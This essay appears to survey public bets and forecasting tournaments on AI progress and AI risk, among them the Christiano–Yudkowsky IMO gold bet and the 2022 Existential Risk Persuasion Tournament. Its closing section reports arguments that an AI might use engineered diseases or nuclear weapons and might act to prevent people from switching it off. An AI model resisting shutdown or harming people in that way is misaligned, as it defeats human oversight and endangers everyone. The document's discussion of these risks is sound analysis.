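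Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the money and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income, so banks would not lend to him, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. Even at 15% he would have owed only about €16,700, though he would have had to risk his collateral. But he wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said, not to find the cheapest loan, and he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. Another reader thought bets made for publicity were slightly harmful, because people take them as evidence of what the bettors believe.

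The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay. Grilo calculated that he needed at least 60% of the repayment to do better than investing in shares, and he expected to get about 90% of it. A reader pointed out that someone who is sure the world is about to end has good reason to spend everything on preventing it and worry about the debt later. The most sincere pessimists may therefore be the least likely to repay. A pessimist could reassure the lender by locking away the repayment, but would then have less to spend now than before the bet. Colbourn considered pledging a house, but had heard that the contract would probably be unenforceable.

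Colbourn has since accepted a bet with Caplan too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, though he thinks pessimists should if they believe what they say. Colbourn's comments to Grilo's readers suggest why he wouldn't. He thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", which left a large chance of having to repay any debts, and he wanted the money for preventing doom.

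If Yudkowsky has to pay in 2030, that will be only weak evidence for Caplan's view over his. Suppose that in 2017 Yudkowsky had given doom by 2030 a 50% chance and Caplan had given it practically none. Survival would then be one bit of evidence for Caplan's view. If Yudkowsky had said 10%, it would be about 0.15 bits. The bet's terms include no probability from either man, so nobody can tell which figure is closer to Yudkowsky's actual estimate. Doom would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but nobody would be alive to evaluate it.

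### Waiting years for the money

Bets about AI often last so long that the stakes could earn more elsewhere. The person who staked $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 could gain $500 in almost eight years, a return of just under 4% a year. A reader complained that an index fund would probably pay more, and that winnings are useless to a bettor who has died. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to partly address the problem with a series of two-year contracts instead of one long one.

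People can also bet without depositing any money and rely on each other's word. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a much larger bet made this way in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it will not. At these odds, someone who thinks the chance is above 20% would expect to gain by taking the first side, and someone who thinks it is lower would expect to gain by taking the second. Both sides call the bet an honour commitment backed by reputation.

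Moll and MacAskill anticipated several ways the figures could mislead. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. They count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and a neutral arbiter will settle anything that remains unclear. The payments rise with consumer prices, but $40,000 may still matter less to a winner in a country that has suddenly become much richer.

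MacAskill's side could collect while the economy was booming, which solves the problem Christiano had when he tried to bet on growth. But the bet is about whether explosive growth will come at all. MacAskill's side would win after either a gradual or a sudden acceleration, so the result could not show whether takeoff was slow. On Yudkowsky's account, growth never takes off, so Moll's side would be ahead until the end.

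Caplan has an even longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if any of several extreme outcomes is plausible for at least one year by the end of 2044. Caplan judges what is plausible. This avoids the risk that official statistics will miss a real change, but Karnofsky has to trust Caplan to rule against himself.

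### When the criteria drift from the disagreement

People who bet on AI usually choose an event they can observe and hope it stands for the larger question they disagree about. Barnett and Besiroglu, for example, offered a bet in response to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Its author wanted the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to raise the alarm.

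Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of their milestones would happen by January 2026, or three to one in their favour for January 2030. Tomás B. took the bet on the earlier date, at $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the later one. The original post's author retracted it, mainly because it had not been constructive.

One reader complained that the offer didn't contradict the post. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance would need to put the chance of reaching at least two milestones above 50% to accept the earlier bet, or above 75% to accept the later one. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who took the warning seriously should give the milestones much more than a 30% chance. Others answered that an AI might take over the world without being able to drive a car or put away dishes.

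Barnett eventually decided that almost every milestone had been badly chosen.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Scores were heading above 90% within a few years, and guessing alone gets 25% |
| A training run on $1 billion of hardware, or of more than 10³⁰ operations | The existing trend would easily reach it in another three and a half years |
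| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test | A program could pass the checks without being correct |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard it was |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near human speed | Probably a good prediction |
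| A Tesla that makes less than one major mistake in 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in their lives |

He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, including its creators', and read the problems himself only after a new model did unexpectedly well on them. The earlier record of 6.9% had been set by a version of GPT-2, an old and weak model. He thought then that he had learned more about the test than about AI. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but moved his forecast for AGI by only a few years.

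His wider view changed more in the following months. In December 2022 he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that, because of ChatGPT, he now thought long chains of reasoning were a much weaker obstacle for language models than he had believed. He had also built a forecasting model whose median date for transformative AI was 2037, and he now expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years, not the twenty he had previously imagined. His overall median was 2047, with transformative AI defined as growth in world output of more than 30% in a year, or something equally significant. He did not list the bet he was losing as a reason for the change.

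Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu conceded in December. A reader told Barnett that the rational response was to accept the short timeline he had bet against. He refused, and distinguished between AI doing very well in college exams and AI radically changing human life, which the reader had treated as one question. His median date for the first had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for the second from about 2070 to 2047. He still thought that war, regulation and other delays could keep the two far apart in time, and said his basic model had not changed.

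A reader warned at the outset that losing such a bet might teach people that AI was close only when it was dangerously late. Barnett's early concession weakens this objection, because he learned from the trend before the deadline. But most of the milestones had not yet happened when he conceded, so he had to rely on evidence other than the milestones themselves.

Another reader wondered whether so few people had accepted the offer because they did not really believe in short timelines. Barnett thought few had noticed how easy the tests were. People who expected disaster soon also had little reason to want money in 2030, so their not accepting the bet is poor evidence of what they believed.

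By January 2023 Barnett had taken the other side, betting Caplan that an AI would do well on his economics midterms. ChatGPT had scored a D on one of them. Caplan thought enthusiasm for AI resembled mass hysteria, and he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold. Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. Barnett, who has already paid his $500 stake, wins $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five. He can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair.

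GPT-4 took the original midterm three months after the bet. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B in three years. At first he suspected that his blog post was in the training data, but friends who knew the field told him it wasn't. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, the model scored 74 out of 90 on an exam from autumn 2023.

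After the first A, Caplan admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him and that this software was an exception to his rule. He did not concede, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing what he would owe. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the same exam himself and also gave GPT-4 an A, but he was not yet sure that it could pass five out of six exams.

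Caplan changed his mind about what language models can do but not about the risk of extinction. In 2026 he wrote that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but in the same post he scoffed at the idea that it could wipe out humanity. These positions are compatible because an exam in labour economics doesn't test what goals an AI has or what it could do to people who tried to stop it. One reader doubted that the exams even show whether AI is useful at work. Another pointed out that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right about 95% of technologies but wrong about every one that transforms the world.

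The writer Scott Alexander had made his own bet in June 2022, about whether AI could draw a scene with each part in its proper place. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he quotes the challenge from his opponent, a reader called Vitor, who thought the problem might be as hard as building general AI. They chose five descriptions, including a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut and a raven with a key in its mouth. According to Surge AI, a company that later judged some of the results, a model had to get three of the five right by 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each. Surge AI gives the stake as $3,000, but Alexander says in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that it was $100.

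Alexander declared victory in September 2022 based on images from Google's Imagen, but independent judges disagreed. The summary of Alexander (2025) says that DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also failed in January 2024, and that ChatGPT 4o succeeded in June 2025, the month of the deadline. The judges at Surge AI had to decide, among other things, whether a basketball was red enough or was orange. Even with fixed descriptions and a pass mark, people could disagree for more than two years about whether the bet was over.

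Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too confident. They gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy the judge by the end of 2023, and none did. A forecast of 50% would have scored 2.3 bits better on a logarithmic score.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was not a party to the bet, accepted that Alexander had won on its specific terms. But in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he denied that AI had therefore solved the general problem of building a whole from its parts. Surge AI had asked a similar question while the bet was still open, because the five descriptions were not very detailed. Alexander's win counts against Vitor's guess only if the two men picked pictures that required the ability Vitor had in mind.

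### Who chooses the question

People bet only on questions they choose to bet on, so a long record of wins can make someone's judgement look better than it is. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) counted more than twenty public bets by Caplan over nearly two decades, with no losses. A writer on Econlib would have expected Caplan to win about sixteen of them just because he took the more reasonable position, and some of his opponents had predicted something very unusual. The writer thought Caplan could easily have lost others, such as a bet that petrol prices would fall sharply over the ten years after 2008.

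Epistemic credit corrects for part of this. If Caplan and everyone sensible give an event a 5% chance, he gains no credit relative to them when it doesn't happen, even if he wins many such bets against people who thought otherwise. But calculating credit requires each side to state a probability, and most bettors agree only on odds. A reader of Econlib (2017) suggested adding up the money Caplan had won instead of counting his victories. This would account for the odds he accepted, but it would still depend on which opponents he found.

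Yudkowsky was impatient with these qualifications. He commented on the same page that Caplan "wins a lot of bets", that this means something important, and that people should beware of being too clever to see it.

By that standard, Yudkowsky's forecasting is hard to judge. In 2022, a reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer suggested that a few people with very deep models of alignment, such as Yudkowsky or Christiano, might do far better than a betting market. A record of scored predictions could support this, but Yudkowsky has made few predictions that anyone can score. Scoring his 2008 debate with Hanson would require the probabilities each man gave beforehand. If his prediction about copying a strawberry came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it, though it could be proved wrong. His bet with Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad is easier to score because both men published probabilities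 and a deadline.

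## The bet on gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it twice as likely as Christiano did, and he won the bet when an AI reached gold in 2025, the last contest that counted. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, who have to write full proofs. They get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. The score needed for gold varies, but contestants usually have to solve about five of the six problems.

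### How the bet arose

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano continued looking for a bet in the comments under the published log of their first conversation about takeoff. Yudkowsky suggested theorem-proving programs, which he thought might soon do something amazing, even if it made no money. He asked what Christiano believed they could not do within five years.

Christiano planned to extrapolate the trend in GPT-f's results. GPT-f was an early theorem prover based on a language model. He thought AI was well over five years from meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Yudkowsky suspected that existing provers lacked one key idea, like the combination of neural networks and search that had made AlphaGo possible, and that somebody might already have published it. He said he would not be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold in 2024.

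Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2024 at about 1%, then at 2%. He put the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. A reader pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%, which he got by doubling theirs, and said he would have to look into the question before going higher.

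Christiano had been at the Olympiad in 2008 and had been relying partly on his memory of it. He then went through the contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would have done. Gold seemed possible in two of the ten years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He found that he had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold. He also thought machines could do most geometry problems, and some kinds of algebra, by mechanical methods. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

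The terms defined the "hardest" problem in advance, usually as problem 6. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arranging things).

Barnett thought the bet would look better if Yudkowsky gave the event well over 50% rather than 16%. Yudkowsky replied that it was very difficult to find anything within five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. He also doubted that anyone could rule out an advance in AI much more than two years ahead, except in the plainest cases. Christiano answered that this depends on how long and robust the trend is, and that he could predict less far ahead in theorem proving because little money had gone into it.

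### The terms and the stakes

Christiano wrote down the terms in February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved some olympiad problems. He gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI built before the contest would win gold between 2022 and 2025 under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

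Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting for epistemic credit, the extra weight a forecaster earns by giving a higher probability to what happens. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in at least one year | 8% | 16% | log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | log₂(92 ÷ 84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano |

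Christiano rounded the second figure to an eighth of a bit. A gold would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, and four years without one would increase Christiano's by about 10%.

Neither could expect to gain much from the bet. Yudkowsky's expected gain, by his own estimate of 16%, was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's, by his own estimate of 8%, was about 0.04 bits. If their estimates had been 60% and 20%, each would have had an expected gain around ten times as large. Yudkowsky would have needed about twenty bets like this one to expect a gain of one bit.

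Christiano knew this, and would have preferred a bigger set of bets. In the comments in 2021 he had imagined eight, each on an event that he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of the eight events happened, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's would double. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky's relative weight would rise by a factor of about 1.6 (Christiano said about 1.5).

Christiano also suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if he won, and asked him to name a higher probability in advance if so. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, for example, he would have earned 1.9 bits if there was a gold, and Christiano would have earned 0.4 bits if there was none.

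One reader thought a factor of two was already "far too strong", because neither man had put much effort into the question. This reader would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by 5% after a gold (0.07 bits) and Christiano's by 0.5% after no gold (0.007 bits). Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but was imperfect evidence of whose underlying model was right, which was what people wanted to know. He moved his sentence about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

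Another reader said that most people in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and put the probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy. He would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. If the reader was right, a gold would count against Christiano but would be little evidence that Yudkowsky forecast better than an ordinary researcher in the field.

### What Christiano promised to change

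Christiano also wrote down how much a gold would change his estimates on larger questions. He gave the first two figures in each row below, and the third is calculated from those two and his 8%, using the rule about averages.

| Claim | In February 2022 | After a gold | If there was no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | About 40% | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | About 50% | 28.3% |

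He would also conclude that his error bars were too narrow, which would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. If an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, his views would shift in the same direction, but by less. A silver or bronze, which he thought maybe 20% likely, would not change his views.

He then listed what the bet would not test:

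- deep facts about intelligence, since he thought both men were optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems
- whether people should extrapolate trends, since this field had almost none
- whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, since few had invested in theorem proving
- whether large investments will come before AI transforms the world, since theorem proving has little economic impact.

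He called it mostly a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked.

Christiano explained that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff by twenty points because it would suggest that social facts and engineering effort limit takeoff, rather than "a slow march" of smooth scaling. If a capable team can solve a neglected problem as soon as it tries, progress could be sudden on any problem people have not yet tried. His figures imply that he thought a gold was about 13% likely if takeoff was going to be hard and about 6% likely if it was not. That difference is modest, and it shifts his estimate so much only because he thought a gold was unlikely.

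### Agreeing on what would count

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its specialised systems had scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard. One commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard* said that traders now gave a 69% chance of a gold by the deadline, so Yudkowsky could expect to win over half a bit. The expected gain works out to about 0.65 bits.

The same discussion quotes DeepMind as saying that the systems took up to three days on some problems, so a gold at that speed would not have met the terms. The systems also solved problem 6, an algebra question about functions, but not problem 3, which counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics. Without his clause about the order of subjects, his 4% prediction would have looked wrong in 2024.

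Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, had a market on whether an AI would win gold. It would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Some traders argued that an AI could qualify by solving the 2024 problems months later, provided it had not seen them in training. Christiano replied on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

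Shortly before that contest, he set out his criteria in full in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

- **Time.** The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company gave no running times and he could not find them out, he would assume that a system which seemed to need a huge amount of computing had taken too long.
- **Marks.** Only complete solutions counted, with no partial credit. The system could write in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It could generate many candidate proofs, but had to choose one for each problem.
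- **Grading.** He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and did not want to argue about whether a proof deserved 6 points or 7.
- **Date.** The developers had to have written the software, built the computers and chosen the settings before the contest. They could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. But a hundred different companies could each try, and one success would be enough.

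The deadline was still unclear after three and a half years. In 2021 Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability "existing by end of 2025", which might have let a company attempt the 2025 problems in December. Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. He said he would probably have given the looser version 10%, in which case Yudkowsky would have gained only 0.68 bits from a gold. Christiano preferred his own wording but would not have thought it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory under the looser one, though he said that would mean they had not been predicting the same event.

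Yudkowsky told a trader on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how the bet had settled, and hoped they would write it up.

### Christiano's account of his error

In the same comment, Christiano explained why he had been so confident at the start. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task in his own area, which he called a classic mistake. Yudkowsky had also been free to choose the prediction he most disagreed with from everything Christiano said, and a forecaster who lets an opponent do that will tend to be tested on his worst predictions.

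He said he had made most of the change in his estimate within a week in 2021, without seeing any new progress in AI, so he did not think his early figures were much evidence of his ability to forecast AI. He thought his bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final estimate of 8% too low, but he gave more weight to the pace of public progress in AI mathematics, which over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

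In his comment, he said he had worried mainly that a more traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Such a program could solve the easiest problem on each day, most geometry problems, and a few mechanical kinds of algebra and number theory problems. He estimated that those abilities would win gold in 10% to 20% of years, and thought they matched what DeepMind's systems did in 2024 fairly well. He had considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems.

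### The result in July 2025

Traders once put the chance of a gold at 85%, but a few days before the contest they put it at 45%. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement by the researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had worked through two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or the internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* copies the announcement, in which OpenAI says the model solved five of the six problems. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof and agreed on a total of 35 points.

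Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35 by solving the same five problems. The contest's coordinators had graded its proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI had not taken part in that arrangement, so its score depends on the judgment of the graders it used, although it published its proofs for anyone to check.

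The threshold for gold was exactly 35 points. Both systems had solved five problems completely, so Christiano did not have to rule on partial credit. Both results came within a week of the contest, so the dispute over the deadline did not matter either. Neither system solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was a combinatorics problem, so his 4% prediction held. The prediction earned him no credit because Yudkowsky had never given a probability to compare with it.

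In 2022, a reader of Christiano's post anticipated that an AI might win gold without solving the hardest problem. He had been on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, and thought Christiano's probabilities for the two achievements were much too close together. He wrote that at the 2015 Olympiad, a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth.

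The evidence that Christiano conceded is second-hand. After OpenAI's announcement, one reader commented under his post that it did not yet meet the standards of the bet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another later replied that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". That reply does not quote Christiano or mention whether he changed his estimates or how Yudkowsky reacted. Under the 2022 terms, Christiano should have moved some of the way towards 40% for transformative AI by 2040 and 50% for a hard takeoff. He had promised a smaller change if the gold came only in the last of the four years and without the hardest problem, as it did.

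### Whether the gold was surprising

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the contest, warned that a result could create excitement without revealing anything new. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this had happened. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates an easy problem at about 5 and a "brutal" one at 50.

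| Problem | Subject | Rating | How the two AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra in place of one simple insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it by the obvious route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it by the obvious route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it by the obvious route |
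| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 it had only one hard problem, an extremely hard one rated 50 for difficulty, and the other five were rated 25 or lower. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated that low. Google's Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode of Gemini, had already solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 American olympiad, and DeepMind's specialised system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Solving the five easier problems therefore could not show that the new models could solve harder problems than earlier systems, and failing the sixth ruled out only extremely fast progress.

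Models already available to the public also did fairly well on the same problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 when given four attempts and earned a good part of the marks on two others. Epoch AI also mentions a professor who claimed to have got a gold-medal score from the same model by organising its work better, without further training, though nobody had independently verified this.

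These facts weaken the gold as evidence of new mathematical ability, but they don't change who won the bet. Christiano had allowed for four contests partly because the difficulty varies from year to year, and he had expected any gold to come from a lucky set of problems. He had feared a year in which four solutions would be enough for gold. In 2025 the luck was instead that five of the problems were easier, though contestants needed all five for gold. The systems had to solve them without a gap in any proof, which Epoch AI grants was a real gain in reliability. Nobody can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, so the models must have become better at judging whether an argument is sound.

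The argument that the result was surprising is based on the kind of system that won. OpenAI said it had used general training methods and long periods of reasoning, not a program designed for the Olympiad. Its researchers had not expected this so soon. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei says that when he joined the company, he thought a gold in 2025 was "really unlikely". In 2021 he had predicted that AI would score 30% on the much easier MATH test by July 2025, and he had thought other forecasters were too optimistic. Even Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, said he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

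The claim of generality is harder to check than the score. Google trained its model further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the contest, but outsiders had only its word for that. The officially graded result was Google's, so it came from the system with more preparation.

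The mathematician Terence Tao raised a related worry, that a team can score far better if it has more time, works on a problem in parallel, submits only its best attempt or quietly withdraws after a failure. He declined to comment on AI results whose methods had not been disclosed before the contest. Christiano's terms addressed some of these points by fixing the time and allowing one proof per problem. They allowed parallel work, because Christiano wanted to know whether any AI could succeed within the limits, and did not specify a computing budget.

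Forecasters had moved their predictions earlier long before the contest. Their median date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also gave probabilities for the event in 2022. Anyone following the subject had therefore done most of their updating before the bet was resolved, and should have updated much less in July 2025 than Christiano's 2022 figures suggest.

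In 2022 Christiano thought a gold would be a reason to raise his probability of a hard takeoff, because it would show that engineering effort can produce a sudden jump in a neglected field. But by 2025 mathematics was no longer neglected, and the winners were language models, on which companies were already spending heavily. The mathematician David White thought METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete had pointed to problems of about an hour and a half at around that time, which is roughly how long an Olympiad problem takes. On that reading the gold was another point on a fairly smooth curve, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field, and it gave him less reason to raise his probability than he had expected.

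Yudkowsky could answer that he had predicted a missing idea and a pair of headlines a year apart, and that the silver of 2024 and the gold of 2025 look much like that. OpenAI's researchers also called their result a research breakthrough, based on an idea few colleagues had believed in. They published little about the method, so outsiders could not easily judge how much of the result came from the idea and how much from greater computing power.

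## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people the same questions about threats to humanity, and offered them money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The experts thought AI was much more dangerous than the superforecasters did, and after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much. When FRI scored the first results in 2025, it found that the experts had forecast AI progress better, but that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

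### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts swap these numbers, including a post on the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. But that post's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the main AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.

The experts had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person decided the cases where the analysts disagreed.

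The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, which eventually mixed superforecasters with experts. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October. They argued mostly in written comments, and each team summarised the main arguments its members had made.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right and it is hard to find earlier events that indicate how things will turn out. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, helped run the new tournament. It offered prizes for good written explanations, which gave experts a reason to explain clearly anything they knew that the superforecasters had missed.

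### How to score a forecast about 2100

For questions about the years up to 2030, FRI can compare the forecasts with what happens. For later years it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the others' forecasts got the highest scores.

This let FRI pay people in 2022 for their answers about 2100, avoiding the difficulty that ruins most bets on doom. It also gave participants no financial reason to report a lower risk than they believed.

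However, it gave them little reason to change their minds. Suppose a superforecaster thinks AI has a 0.4% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and predicts that the median expert will say 3%. She scores well on that prediction if the experts do say 3%. If an expert then convinces her that 3% is correct, she should raise her own forecast, but she has no reason to change her prediction about the experts, so her score for it stays the same. The prizes for explanations didn't change this, because they rewarded only persuasive writing.

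On the short-range questions participants did have a reason to listen, because a better forecast would earn a better score.

People who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. Both figures are below the median for all superforecasters. If people with this skill also tend to be more accurate about the distant future, that is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

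Hadshar and FRI give several reasons for caution about the reciprocal scores. Earlier research linked these scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

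### What the two groups predicted

FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The expert group had about 30 AI specialists. These are the groups' final median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
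| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was eight times as high. Both groups' estimates were far below those of MIRI's leadership, and neither group's median for extinction was close to the 10% to 25% that Dario Amodei has given for a catastrophic outcome. The tournament's definitions of catastrophe and extinction don't cover a future in which AI takes permanent control but leaves most people alive, so its figures can't be compared directly with Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover.

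The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the likeliest cause of a catastrophe by 2100, but considered AI the likeliest cause of extinction.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

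FRI asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous ideas. It also asked about total risk separately, so the last row is not the sum of the others.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. FRI reports that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But a reader of the announcement pointed out that the experts gave nuclear extinction a 0.55% chance, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure, so in relative terms the two groups disagreed almost as much about nuclear extinction as about AI. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for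 others, so part of the disagreement about AI may come from a general difference in how readily people expect disaster.

Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, and only in the survey after the tournament. They may have thought that AI was less dangerous than nuclear war in most respects but had received much less attention.

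### What they argued about

Many of the sceptics' arguments were about the practical difficulty of killing everyone. They argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from hunting them down. They also argued that people would fight back and that AI might improve their defences. Others answered that AI could use several weapons, such as engineered diseases or nuclear missiles, that it might have reason to prevent people from switching it off, and that it would need to succeed only once.

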